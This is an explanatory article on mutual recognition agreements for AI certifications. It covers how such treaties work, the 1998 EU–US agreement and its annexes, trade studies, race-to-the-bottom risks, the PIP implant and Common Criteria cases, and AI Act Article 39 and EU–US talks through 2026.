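# Mutual recognition agreements for national AI certifications and assessments

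## What mutual recognition means and how an agreement works

A company that wants to sell an AI system in several countries may have to prove in each one that the system meets the local rules. For example, before hospitals in one country can use software that reads chest X-rays for signs of disease, a laboratory there might have to measure its accuracy and an auditor might have to review the developer's records. The next country might then require much the same work from its own laboratory. A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) is a treaty under which each government accepts assessments done by approved bodies in the other's territory, usually against the importing country's own rules, so the developer can have the work done at home. Without such a treaty, exporters often have to use laboratories in the importing country, and the European Commission's *Survey on Mutual Recognition Agreements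 (MRAs)* (2023) describes the added time and cost as especially burdensome for small companies.

Governments have signed MRAs since the 1990s for telecommunications equipment, machinery and other goods. *Recital 127*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, states that the European Commission should pursue such agreements for AI with countries outside the EU. MRAs could reduce duplicate testing, but they could also cause a race to the bottom, in which strictness declines because developers can choose the most lenient rule-maker or assessor and still reach every market.

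Conformity assessment means checking, by test, inspection, audit or self-declaration, that a product or system meets stated requirements. An organisation that does this for others is a conformity assessment body. It may be a government agency, a trade association or a private company, according to *Mutual recognition agreements*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database. Under EU law, an authorised body of this kind is called a notified body. The AI Act uses the term "high-risk AI system" for a category of systems that must pass a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses them.

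People often confuse accreditation with designation. Accreditation is an authoritative body's formal confirmation that an assessment body is competent. Designation is when a government names an assessment body to do work under a particular agreement. A laboratory can be accredited without any government having designated it.

Some tests of AI systems fall outside mutual recognition agreements. Governments also examine frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, through safety institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute. These institutes run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation provides evidence about a model but does not certify that it meets a legal requirement.

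### Trusting the tests, the rules or the accreditors

"Mutual recognition" covers arrangements that require very different amounts of trust. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, an OECD working paper by Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), classifies these arrangements for industrial goods, and its distinctions apply to AI with little difficulty.

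Suppose Korea and Japan had an ordinary MRA covering diagnostic software. A Korean laboratory would test the X-ray system against Japanese rules, following Japanese procedures, and Japan would accept the certificate. Japan would rely on the laboratory's technical competence and its knowledge of Japanese requirements, but not on Korean law. Japan's safety objectives, technical rules and assessment procedures would stay the same.

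Equivalence goes much further. Japan would accept that Korea's rules, and not only its tests, achieve the same protection, so software built and assessed to Korean rules could enter Japan unchanged. Japan would then depend on Korean legislators and regulators as well as Korean laboratories. It would still decide whether to grant equivalence, often product by product. Instead of deciding case by case, a few countries accept each other's rules by default, with exceptions that are hard to obtain. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and attributed both to unusually deep economic integration and shared institutions.

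The wording of an agreement does not always make clear which of these types it is. In the text of the EU–Swiss agreement published by EUR-Lex (2017), the parties accept each other's reports, certificates, authorisations and conformity marks, wording that could describe any MRA. But in many of the sectors the agreement covers, they have treated their legislation as equivalent. The EU calls such a treaty an "enhanced" MRA, and by 2016 it had come to prefer this type to the traditional one.

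Private arrangements among accreditation bodies involve no treaty. Each member body agrees to treat the others' accreditations as equal to its own, trusting their judgement of who is competent, after experts from fellow members have inspected its work. Until the end of 2025 two organisations ran the main global arrangements, one for laboratories and inspection bodies and the other for certifiers. On 1 January 2026 a single society registered in New Zealand replaced both, as IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations and Strengthens Worldwide* (2026) announced. These arrangements do not bind governments. A regulator may accept a certificate because a member accredited the laboratory, but is not obliged to.

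These differences affect how a race to the bottom could happen. Under an ordinary MRA, a developer must still meet the importing country's rules, so a race could only happen through lenient assessors. Under equivalence, a developer could also seek out the most lenient rules the importing country has accepted. Accreditation is the usual defence against lenient assessors. In the EU, certification bodies compete for customers across the market, but each member state has only one accreditation body, and accreditors may not compete. Correia de Brito and colleagues thought this was enough to prevent a race to the bottom among certifiers. The United States allows several accreditation bodies, subject to peer review.

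A country can also accept foreign results without any agreement. Japan, for instance, designated seven assessment bodies abroad under its law on electrical appliances to avoid the effort of negotiating a formal MRA. An MRA is of little use where a regulator accepts the supplier's own declaration of conformity, because there is no third-party certificate to recognise.

### The steps of an agreement

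The 1998 *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* between the United States and the European Community became a model for many later treaties, and its articles are a useful guide to how such agreements work.

The general text of a mutual recognition agreement creates its institutions, but the obligation to accept results exists only in the sectoral annexes. Each annex sets out the laws and products it covers, the authorities that may designate assessment bodies, and the criteria those authorities must apply. The 1998 treaty had six annexes, from telecommunications equipment to recreational craft. AI would need its own annex or a place in an existing one, such as the annex on medical devices. The EU currently has agreements with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. The European Commission noted in 2023 that most of these agreements were more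 than 20 years old and might not cover recent regulatory requirements.

Each side then designates its assessment bodies and proposes them to the other, which has 60 days to confirm or oppose each proposal. If the receiving side contests a body's competence with documented evidence, or asks for 30 more days to check such evidence, the body stays off the list, and a joint committee may order a verification. The designating authority remains responsible for its bodies and must audit or assess them regularly. Twenty years after the treaty's adoption, the two sides were still adopting measures such as *Decision No 59/2018 of the Joint Committee* (EUR-Lex, 2018), on the listing of bodies for electromagnetic compatibility.

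An annex may also provide for a confidence-building period, whose length it sets, so that regulators can study each other's methods. Acceptance becomes compulsory only after this period ends successfully, and either side can delay the transition by documenting that its conditions have not been met. A sceptical regulator has the most leverage at this stage because it can delay without breaching the agreement.

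Once an annex is in operation, each side accepts the results of the other's listed bodies. The treaty expressly excludes acceptance of the other side's standards or technical regulations. It also excludes treating them as equivalent, unless an annex provides for it. The obligations bind only the two parties, so if the EU accepts Japanese laboratories under a separate treaty, the United States does not have to accept them. Four countries that wanted full coverage through bilateral treaties would therefore need six.

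A joint committee oversees the agreement. Each side has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. Each side must normally announce relevant changes in its law 60 days before they take effect, and new assessment procedures go to the committee so that the two sides can try to bring them within the agreement. Because AI rules change so often, dealing with such changes might become the committee's main work.

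Either side can challenge a listed body in writing, with objective reasons, and the body may reply. A sectoral committee has ten days to settle the dispute, and the joint committee has another ten. If neither decides, the challenging side can have the body suspended on request. Permanent removal is harder, because the body stays on the list if its home government defends it. But a suspension lasts until both sides agree on the body's future, so it can have nearly the same effect as removal. Certificates issued before the suspension normally stay valid, though a regulator may reject them on health, safety or environmental grounds.

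The importing country remains responsible for market surveillance, the policing of products already on the market. If a product endangers people or breaks the rules, the country's regulator may order a recall, ban further imports or withdraw the product, even if a foreign laboratory has certified it. The regulator must inform the other side, with reasons, within fifteen days. Each government also keeps the right to set its own level of protection, and may leave the agreement or a single annex on six months' notice.

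Mutual recognition agreements (MRAs) presuppose that the partners' systems are already similar. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements and is therefore closely related to AI law, also allows for MRAs. Its preamble, quoted in Springlex's *Article 34 Mutual recognition agreements* (2024), describes the partners as countries with a comparable level of technical development and a compatible approach to conformity assessment.

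### What WTO law requires

No country has to sign an MRA. However, Article 6.1 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement), which binds all WTO members, says they "shall ensure, whenever possible" that they accept the results of other members' conformity assessment procedures, even where those procedures differ from their own. This applies only if the importing country is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives an assurance of conformity equivalent to that of its own. The importing country may first want consultations about the lasting competence of the foreign bodies, and accreditation against international guides counts as evidence of that competence. It may also limit acceptance to designated bodies.

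The rest of the article imposes even weaker obligations. Members must design their procedures to allow acceptance "as far as practicable". They are "encouraged" to negotiate MRAs when another member asks, and to let foreign assessment bodies take part in their own procedures on terms as good as those for domestic bodies. For equivalence of rules, the standard in Article 2.7 of the same agreement is "positive consideration". It would be hard to fault a government that examined foreign results and remained unconvinced, though one that refused even to look at them would have a weak case.

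Regional trade agreements sometimes add a little pressure to accept a partner's assessment results. Correia de Brito and colleagues examined 99 of them and found that nearly half promote such acceptance, and many of these require a party to explain a refusal. In 2024 the WTO committee in charge of the TBT Agreement also issued guidelines for regulators, which create no new obligations. In *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment*, ILAC welcomed the guidelines' remarks on the value of accreditation, though as an association of accreditation bodies it is an interested party.

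It is unsettled whether Article 6 applies to AI at all. Governments have notified AI measures to the TBT committee, but *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) lists whether AI fits the TBT framework as an open problem. The TBT Agreement covers products but not services. X-ray software built into a scanner looks like part of a product, but the same software sold to hospitals as an online subscription looks much more like a service.

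### A worked example: four markets

How much an MRA saves depends on what a developer is paying for. Suppose the X-ray developer wants to sell in its home country and three others, and faces three costs in each (all figures are invented). Tests that all four countries require in the same form, such as accuracy on a standard set of scans, cost €100,000. Checks specific to one country cost €30,000, and changing the product and its documentation to meet that country's rules costs €150,000.

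| Invented costs, in thousands of euros | No recognition | MRAs with all three countries | Equivalence with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Country-specific checks | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| Meeting each country's rules | 600 | 600 | 150 |
| Total | 1,120 | 820 | 280 |

Under the MRAs, one home laboratory runs the shared tests once, and the results count towards all four certificates. This saves €300,000, or 27 per cent. Equivalence saves €840,000, or 75 per cent, because the developer builds and documents a single version. The developer pays *n*(*T* + *S* + *R*) without recognition, *T* + *n*(*S* + *R*) under MRAs and *T* + *S* + *R* under equivalence, where *T* is the cost of the shared tests, *S* the cost of one country's specific checks, *R* the cost of meeting one country's rules and *n* the number of markets. An MRA therefore saves *T*/(*T* + *S* + *R*)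 of what equivalence would save, here about 36 per cent. The real proportions for AI may be quite different, but for trade in goods Correia de Brito and colleagues concluded that differing rules cause most of the cost of technical barriers, and a traditional MRA does not remove those differences.

The savings depend on how far the countries agree on test methods. If each country required its own datasets and measures, so that only €20,000 of the testing overlapped and the country-specific checks rose to €110,000, the MRAs would save just €60,000. The developer could still deal with one familiar laboratory and avoid queues abroad, benefits that the table omits. Private accreditation arrangements could save as much as the MRAs if all three foreign regulators chose to accept the home laboratory's results.

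Updates, by contrast, increase the saving. Suppose a new version of the software needs a complete reassessment a year later but no further adaptation to any country's rules. The second round costs €520,000 without recognition and €220,000 with MRAs, a saving of 58 per cent. An MRA is therefore worth more for a product that regulators want retested often than for one they certify once. AI systems may well be products of the first kind, because developers revise them continually.

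## Trade agreements before AI: what they saved and where they failed

### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

The 1998 agreement grew out of American exporters' fear that they would lose business to European competitors as EU member states removed barriers among themselves in the late 1980s to build the single market. Neither the US nor the EU would rewrite its rules to match the other's, so negotiators turned to recognising each other's tests. The Trans-Atlantic Business Dialogue, a lobby of chief executives from both sides, campaigned under the motto "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere", and some supporters predicted savings of more than $1.5 billion.

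In a case study for their OECD paper, Correia de Brito and colleagues found that by 2016 only two of the six sectoral annexes were in operation, covering about a fifth of the expected trade. A third annex has since come into full use.

| Annex | Planned transition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
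| Recreational craft | 18 months | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never in operation |
| Medical devices | 3 years, extended by 2 | Defunct from 2003 |
| Pharmaceutical inspections | 3 years | Complete for human medicines in 2019, for veterinary medicines in 2026 |

Telecommunications was the easiest sector because manufacturers everywhere increasingly relied on the same international standards. But from 1998 the EU allowed telecoms manufacturers to declare conformity themselves, and in 2004 it did the same for electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device interferes with other equipment). American exporters then no longer needed a certificate, so the annexes covering these two areas mainly helped Europeans selling to the United States.

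The annex on recreational craft failed for a different reason. American boatbuilders already had good relations with European certifiers and saw little need for new certifiers at home. When the EU added noise and emissions requirements, the annex still covered only safety, and it fell out of use. An annex on AI could easily fall out of use in the same way, given how quickly legislators are adding requirements.

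The EU and the US disagreed over who should check electrical safety laboratories. European manufacturers needed approval under the procedures of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, while American manufacturers could simply declare that they met European rules. The annex required OSHA to rely on European authorities for on-site reviews of European laboratories. OSHA was unhappy that many of the applications it received were incomplete or not in English. It rejected some, insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, and from October 2000 asked for a fee to cover the cost. The European Commission considered this a breach of the treaty. Correia de Brito and colleagues thought that a working joint committee could have settled matters such as language, but there was little goodwill on either side. The American electrical goods industry had opposed the annex from the start because OSHA's procedures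 shielded it from foreign competitors.

The annex on medical devices was to cover reports on manufacturers' quality systems and some product evaluations, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1998), the US government's official journal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts classified the risks of devices differently, and the annex needed a 21-page table just to list the American device types. The regulators did not finish the agreed confidence-building work in the original three years or in a two-year extension. One FDA official said that the agency would not compromise its health mission for the trade balance, and complained that it had too little money for the extra work. Under the preamble to the treaty, formally the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition*, recognition must offer as much assurance as a party's own procedures, which gave the reluctant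 FDA some support for its position.

### Twenty-one years to accept a factory inspection

The pharmaceutical annex covered only inspections of factories against good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines safely and consistently. Neither side had to accept the other's approval of a medicine. Even so, the FDA wanted to examine the laws and inspection practices of every EU member state before it would accept their reports, and the three-year transition ended without a result. Canada evaluated all 15 EU members in less time, so the work was feasible.

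The two sides tried again in the 2010s. In *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, the FDA official Abdoo (2019) recounted that FDA experts travelled to Europe from 2014 to watch EU officials audit each of the 28 national inspectorates. The FDA also arranged to exchange confidential reports and checked each country's safeguards against conflicts of interest. It recognised the first group of member states in November 2017 and the last, Slovakia, in July 2019, 21 years after the treaty was signed. The annex took effect for veterinary medicines in May 2023, when the FDA accepted 16 member states, and the FDA finished assessing the others in May 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's guide *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Human vaccines and plasma-derived medicines are still outside the agreement's working scope, and each side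 may still inspect factories in the other's territory at any time.

Once in force, the annex reduced duplication. Before then, the two sides had sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even if it had a strong record, according to the FDA's guide. By December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports. Routine surveillance inspections there fell by a quarter, according to the agency's annual report for that year, quoted in *MRA: 25% less FDA Inspection in the EU*. The agency could then send inspectors to riskier factories elsewhere.

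The Commission had concluded long before this, in a 2004 staff paper, that new ordinary MRAs were not worth negotiating unless the partners' rules were already aligned, and that a political agreement could not guarantee results when an independent agency had to carry it out. Its experience with other partners was also mixed. The agreements with Australia and New Zealand worked well but covered little trade, while Canada wanted control over European assessors of medical devices. A separate 2004 agreement with the United States on marine equipment was much easier to conclude because both sides already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization.

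### What the trade studies measured

Economists have mostly studied whether MRAs increase trade. The most detailed evidence comes from *Regionalism in standards* (2008), in which Chen and Mattoo built a dataset of agreements on standards and matched it to industry-level trade between 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. To estimate how trade changed when an agreement took effect, they controlled for anything particular to an exporter's or importer's industry in a given year, and for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance.

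The working-paper version, Chen and Mattoo (2004), gives estimates in logarithms. For an MRA open to products from anywhere, the coefficient on trade between the partners is 0.636, an increase of about 89 per cent (*e*^0.636 ≈ 1.89). Imports from other countries more than doubled. Some MRAs, such as the EU's with Australia and New Zealand, have restrictive rules of origin, which deny the benefit to products made elsewhere. Under these MRAs, imports from excluded countries fell by 38 per cent, while trade between the partners rose more than tenfold. Chen and Mattoo suggested that this rise was so large because the partners had traded very little in those industries before. It would be unwise to expect a similar increase for AI.

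Other studies find smaller effects and differ on which firms benefit. *Trade effects of regional standards liberalization* (Baller, 2007) found that MRAs made firms more likely to export and increased how much they sold, but the effect on new exporters was much stronger. Correia de Brito and colleagues report that, in Baller's results for telecoms equipment, existing exporters gained little or nothing. *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, a policy brief by Guinea, Sharma and colleagues, reports roughly the opposite finding from Jang (2018). Across 22 manufacturing sectors, exports rose by 50 per cent for firms already in the market and by 12.5 per cent through new entrants.

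There is also disagreement about whether recognition increases trade more than harmonisation, in which countries adopt the same rules. Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha (2012) studied regional trade agreements using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. They say in their abstract that mutual recognition increases trade more than harmonisation, and attribute this to the recognition of conformity assessment. Correia de Brito and colleagues write that the same research found that harmonising standards increases trade more, and that recognition does so only for assessment procedures.

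Policymakers most often repeat a figure from Cernat (2022), *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?*, a brief for the think tank ECIPE. Cernat compiled three earlier studies, including those by Baller and by Chen and Mattoo, and concluded that MRAs raise the value of exports by 15 to 40 per cent and the probability of exporting by up to 50 per cent. The European Commission (2023) then told exporters that MRAs could increase trade "by up to 40%", the top of that range. Cernat also reported a Commission survey with just over 200 replies. About a third of respondents used an MRA, and 80 per cent of those users named lower costs as a reason. Since firms chose whether to answer, the survey is weak evidence about exporters in general.

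Guinea and colleagues gave much larger figures for a proposed EU–US agreement on machinery and electrical equipment: between $24.8 billion and $74.7 billion in additional exports for the two sides together. But they assumed that the agreement would cut trade costs by 2 to 6 per cent and used a model of the world economy to calculate the effects. They therefore estimated what a saving of that size might be worth without showing that an MRA would produce one. Industry associations that would benefit from the agreement paid for the work.

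Correia de Brito and colleagues were more cautious than these authors. They reviewed an earlier survey of the literature in which six of nine qualitative studies of MRAs found a clear increase in trade, as did two of three statistical studies. The third statistical study did not, but it looked at the EU–Australia agreement only two or three years after it began, which may have been too soon. They also pointed out that technical barriers still added around 20 per cent to the cost of transatlantic trade in telecoms equipment, which had a working MRA, compared with 6.5 per cent in electrical goods, which did not. They thought duplicate tests accounted for no more than a few percentage points of such costs.

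These studies counted exports and exporters but did not measure safety outcomes such as injuries, recalls or defective products, so an MRA that increased trade by letting dangerous goods through would look like a success. The researchers also lacked good data on what firms paid for assessment before and after an agreement, and on how often firms used the agreement. Governments know little more. Abdoo wrote that when the FDA asked the US National Academies to examine such arrangements around the world, their committee found "a surprising lack of data" on successes and challenges.

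### How a race to the bottom would work

The case for a race to the bottom is strongest under equivalence. Suppose three countries require diagnostic software to detect 80, 85 and 90 per cent of tumours. If each accepts the others' rules, a developer can build to 80 per cent and sell in all three. In the model behind their estimates, Chen and Mattoo treat mutual recognition of standards in just this way, as a downward harmonisation to the lowest standard in the group:

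*s* = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the countries' standards and *s* is the standard that firms actually meet. The result assumes that buyers cannot see how safe a product is, so no firm gains by exceeding the minimum. The model also holds each country's standard fixed, whereas in a true race to the bottom governments would respond by lowering theirs. The strictest country may relax its rules because they no longer keep out weaker products and only burden its own developers, or the most lenient may lower its standard further to attract business.

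History is somewhat reassuring about that further step. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel found that trade between Europe and America had tended to make food and environmental rules stricter. Within the EU, too, common standards were usually close to those of strict members such as Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, which had enough economic weight to insist on them. But countries negotiated those rules together, and equivalence does not require them to negotiate common rules.

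Some economists would welcome some lowering of standards. In an article on a proposed EU–US trade deal, Mattoo recommended that when the two sides harmonised a rule, they should start from the less strict version unless evidence showed it was inadequate. Strict standards can shut out exporters from poorer countries without making anyone safer. This argument is weaker for AI because regulators often lack the evidence to tell whether a looser rule is adequate.

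Under an ordinary MRA, developers can choose their assessor but not the rules. Suppose two laboratories each charge €100,000 to test X-ray software against the same Japanese requirements (all figures are invented). The strict one fails 30 per cent of systems at the first attempt and the lenient one 10 per cent, and each failure costs the developer €300,000 in repairs and lost sales. The average total cost is then €190,000 at the strict laboratory and €130,000 at the lenient one. The lenient laboratory could raise its fee by half and still be cheaper overall. A developer whose software would pass either test has no reason to prefer the lenient laboratory, so leniency appeals most to developers with the weakest products.

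A laboratory may also have a financial reason to be lenient. If leniency brings in ten more clients a year at a profit of €20,000 each, the laboratory earns an extra €200,000. If suspension would cost it €2 million, leniency is profitable on average as long as the chance of suspension is below 10 per cent a year. An MRA can make this problem worse by letting clients choose foreign laboratories as well. It also leaves the supervision of those laboratories to a government whose own citizens may not be the ones harmed. For example, a Korean authority would be supervising laboratories on behalf of Japanese patients.

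Cernat counts the same competition as a benefit because a wider choice of assessors lowers prices, especially for small firms. Competition could lower both prices and standards. It is likely to lower only prices where regulators or customers can tell a careful assessor from a careless one, which they often cannot do with a new technology.

### The PIP breast implants

One assessor's failure can spread widely through the EU single market and beyond. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold silicone breast implants under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. The certificate allowed PIP to sell throughout the EU, and the company also exported well beyond it. In 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Around 300,000 women worldwide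 had received PIP implants. A French court later sentenced the company's founder to prison for fraud.

The EU's Court of Justice described the assessor's role in its 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never had the implants tested or examined the company's business records, which might have shown what silicone the company was buying. The court held that EU law at the time imposed no general duty to test devices, examine business records or make surprise visits. A notified body had to act only if it had evidence that a device might not comply.

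PIP is therefore weak evidence for a race to the bottom in the strict sense. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the company chose TÜV Rheinland for its leniency, and another notified body that did only what the law required might also have been deceived. The law required too little. Still, a second regulator's inspection can be valuable. In 2000 the FDA inspected PIP's factory because the company wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and sent a warning letter about manufacturing faults. If the medical device annex had worked as intended, the FDA could have relied on European reports for inspections of that kind.

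### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, are a closer parallel to AI certification. Developers pay commercial laboratories to evaluate products such as firewalls and smart cards, and a national body reviews the work and issues the certificate. Under an arrangement dating from around 2000, member countries accepted one another's certificates up to the fourth of seven assurance levels, which indicate how thoroughly the evaluators examined a product.

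In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security researcher Ross Anderson argued that because the developer picks and pays the laboratory, it will look for the most lenient one, as in the example of the two laboratories. Anderson reasoned from incentives and did not measure how often this happened.

In 2014 the members limited recognition, which now normally stops at the second level. It goes higher only if the evaluation follows a "collaborative protection profile", a document in which governments, developers and laboratories jointly set out the security requirements and tests for one type of product. The members wanted comparable and reproducible results across countries at a reasonable cost. They did not say that they had caught lenient laboratories, but distrust of distant evaluators probably played some part, since a group of European countries that had built up closer trust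 continued to recognise one another's certificates at higher levels.

### Which remedies have worked

Members of the Common Criteria arrangement were already assessing one another's certification bodies periodically before 2014, but this was not enough to preserve the broader scope of recognition. Peer assessment can show that a body is competent and follows its procedures, but it is less good at showing that two competent laboratories would reach the same verdict on the same product. The protection profiles address that problem by leaving the evaluator less to decide, but experts have to write one for each type of product and keep it up to date. That could be a heavy burden for AI, where test methods are still changing.

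The threat of suspension deters only if it is credible, and the PIP case casts some doubt on that. TÜV Rheinland is still a notified body, although a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021. The EU mostly raised the minimum requirements instead. From 2013 it called for unannounced audits of manufacturers and sent teams from the Commission and other member states to help assess notified bodies. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years, with tests on samples.

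These measures address the failures in the PIP case quite precisely, but nobody has shown how much safer they have made devices. The stricter regulation also required notified bodies to qualify again, and there were too few of them to reassess every device in time. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028, partly to avoid shortages in hospitals.

The pharmaceutical annex almost entirely avoids the problem of competing assessors because it recognises public inspectorates, and a manufacturer cannot pick a more lenient one without moving its factory. This, together with the narrow scope and the years of observed audits, probably explains why the FDA eventually became willing to rely on European reports. However, the published results are counts of inspections avoided, and Abdoo acknowledged that the agency needed more than operational data to judge the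 agreement.

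## AI certification in European law and EU–US talks, 2020 to 2026

In February 2020 the European Commission proposed in a white paper that high-risk AI systems should pass a conformity assessment before reaching the EU market. An early trade objection came from ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies. In its *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission's White Paper* (12 June 2020), ITIF argued that the assessments would be a non-tariff barrier, meaning a rule other than a customs duty that makes importing harder.

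ITIF also complained about where the testing would take place. It expected the EU to accept only notified bodies located in its member states, although the Commission opposed such location requirements at the WTO. The response described limited access to certification as a barrier to market entry that the EU and the United States had already had to deal with in other sectors. But ITIF treated international cooperation on the tests as a fallback and would have preferred the EU to rethink pre-market assessment altogether.

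ITIF also warned that Europe would have too few standards and competent assessors, as had happened with its new medical device rules. This was largely right. When EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's main duties in 2026, they blamed late standards and delays in setting up assessment frameworks in the member states. ITIF's trade forecast is harder to judge. It thought the tests would almost certainly reduce both the number of exporters and the amount each sold, but it relied on research on other kinds of regulation, and the AI duties in question still do not apply.

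### What Article 39 allows

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly addresses the complaint about location. Article 39 allows a body established under the law of a non-EU country to do the work of a notified body if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country. The body must also meet the requirements in Article 31 or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". Those requirements include independence from developers, competent staff, confidentiality and liability insurance. Article 31 also requires a notified body to be established under a member state's law, which a foreign body cannot be, and this may be one reason the Act accepts equivalent compliance.

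"Equivalent" here describes the assessors, not the rules. A Korean laboratory authorised under Article 39 would still check X-ray software against European requirements, so the article provides for an ordinary MRA. Article 39 is less flexible than Japan's approach to electrical appliances, because the EU cannot authorise a foreign body without an agreement.

Recital 127 of the AI Act says the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements, in line with the EU's commitments under the TBT Agreement, and explore other international instruments. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves, and this one names no partner and sets no deadline.

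The EU appears to have concluded no agreement under Article 39 of the AI Act by December 2026. It signed its seven MRAs before the Act existed, and they cover only the sectors listed in their annexes.

There is also little urgency, because the duties that would create demand for certificates do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026. It left Article 39 unchanged but postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. Systems used in listed fields, such as recruitment and education, must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

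### How little an agreement would cover

Developers assess their own systems in most of the fields on the AI Act's list, so an MRA would have no certificates to cover in those fields. The table combines the rules in Article 43 with the Omnibus changes.

| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Role for an Article 39 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, European standards fully applied | Developer or notified body, as the developer chooses | Optional |
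| Biometric systems, standards missing or only partly applied | Notified body | Yes |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions | A public authority takes the notified body's place | None |
| The seven other listed fields, including employment, education and credit scoring | Developer | None |
| Regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Depends on the product law; often a notified body | Yes, where the product needs a notified body |
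| Machinery, vehicles and aircraft | Depends on separate laws for each sector | None |

How many systems need a notified body will depend on progress with harmonised standards, the European technical standards that developers can follow to show that they meet the law. A developer of facial recognition software can assess its own system only if it has applied these standards in full. Some product laws also let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following standards, and manufacturers can still do this if the standards they apply also cover all the AI requirements. Demand for notified bodies could therefore be highest in the first years, before the standards are complete. Earlier MRAs took so long to come into operation that a new one could easily arrive after that demand had fallen.

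An agreement would probably matter most for medical devices, because EU law requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software, including the X-ray system in the earlier example, whatever standards the developer follows. Even then, not every competent laboratory could certify these devices. The Omnibus introduced codes that specify which types of AI system a body may assess, so a body approved for biometrics could not certify medical software without further approval.

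An existing MRA does not offer a lasting way around Article 39. The EU already accepts some American bodies for radio equipment, which is one of the regulated product groups, and Article 43 lets notified bodies approved under a product law check the AI requirements as well. But the Omnibus limits that permission to 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it will end in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. After that, a notified body will need a designation under the AI Act itself, which a foreign body could get only through Article 39.

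The Omnibus also reduced the possible scope of an agreement by moving machinery out of the AI Act's assessment system. Recognition for an AI-controlled industrial robot would now have to come under the EU's Machinery Regulation. Under another change, the Commission's AI Office will supervise most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and the Commission is responsible for any third-party assessment these systems need before sale. This could prevent foreign assessors from assessing some products of the largest American developers.

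### Why general-purpose models receive no certificate

General-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, do not go through conformity assessment under the AI Act. High-risk classification depends on what a system is for, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The Act instead gives developers of these models continuing duties, such as keeping technical documentation and, for the most capable models, evaluating and reducing serious risks. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce these duties.

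Developers can rely on a code of practice to show how they meet these duties. However, the preamble to the Omnibus states that the codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that someone who follows a harmonised standard meets the law. No notified body examines the model, so there is no certificate for another country to accept. A diagnostic product built on a general-purpose model could receive a certificate, but it would cover only the product. Safety institutes evaluate frontier models, but outside this system.

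### The Trade and Technology Council

The EU and the United States created the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in 2021 as a forum for ministers and officials to coordinate policy on trade and new technologies. Business groups saw it as a chance to obtain mutual recognition. In their industry-funded brief, Guinea and colleagues urged the TTC to conclude an agreement on machinery and electrical equipment. Such an agreement would have covered AI only as a component of those goods.

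On AI, the TTC started with definitions and measurement. Its main plan was the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*, published on 1 December 2022. Three expert groups were to work on shared terms, on standards and tools, and on monitoring risks. The two sides also planned a public collection of metrics and methods for measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy, and wanted interoperable tests so that each side could understand the other's results.

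The roadmap's objectives did not include mutual recognition of assessments. The two governments acknowledged that they might disagree about how much to regulate and how much to leave voluntary, and stated that the collection of metrics would not constrain either side's regulators. Still, agreement on how to measure accuracy could have made a later MRA more valuable. The roadmap also noted that such agreement is difficult for AI because an accuracy score alone does not show whether a system is acceptable, which depends on where people use it and what harm its mistakes could cause there.

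The results were modest. At the TTC's sixth ministerial meeting, held in Leuven in April 2024, the two sides announced an updated list of agreed definitions of AI terms, according to the joint statement published by the White House. They also set up a dialogue on benchmarks, risks and other subjects between the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They mentioned cooperation on conformity assessment in the statement's section on sustainable trade rather than the one on AI, and said they were only "exploring potential avenues".

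The EU and US expanded mutual recognition for some goods during the same period. In May 2023, for example, they extended the pharmaceutical annex of the 1998 MRA to veterinary medicines. Both already had binding rules for medicine factories, and public inspectors who enforced them. For AI, the European law was not yet in force and US federal guidance was voluntary, so there were no assessments to recognise.

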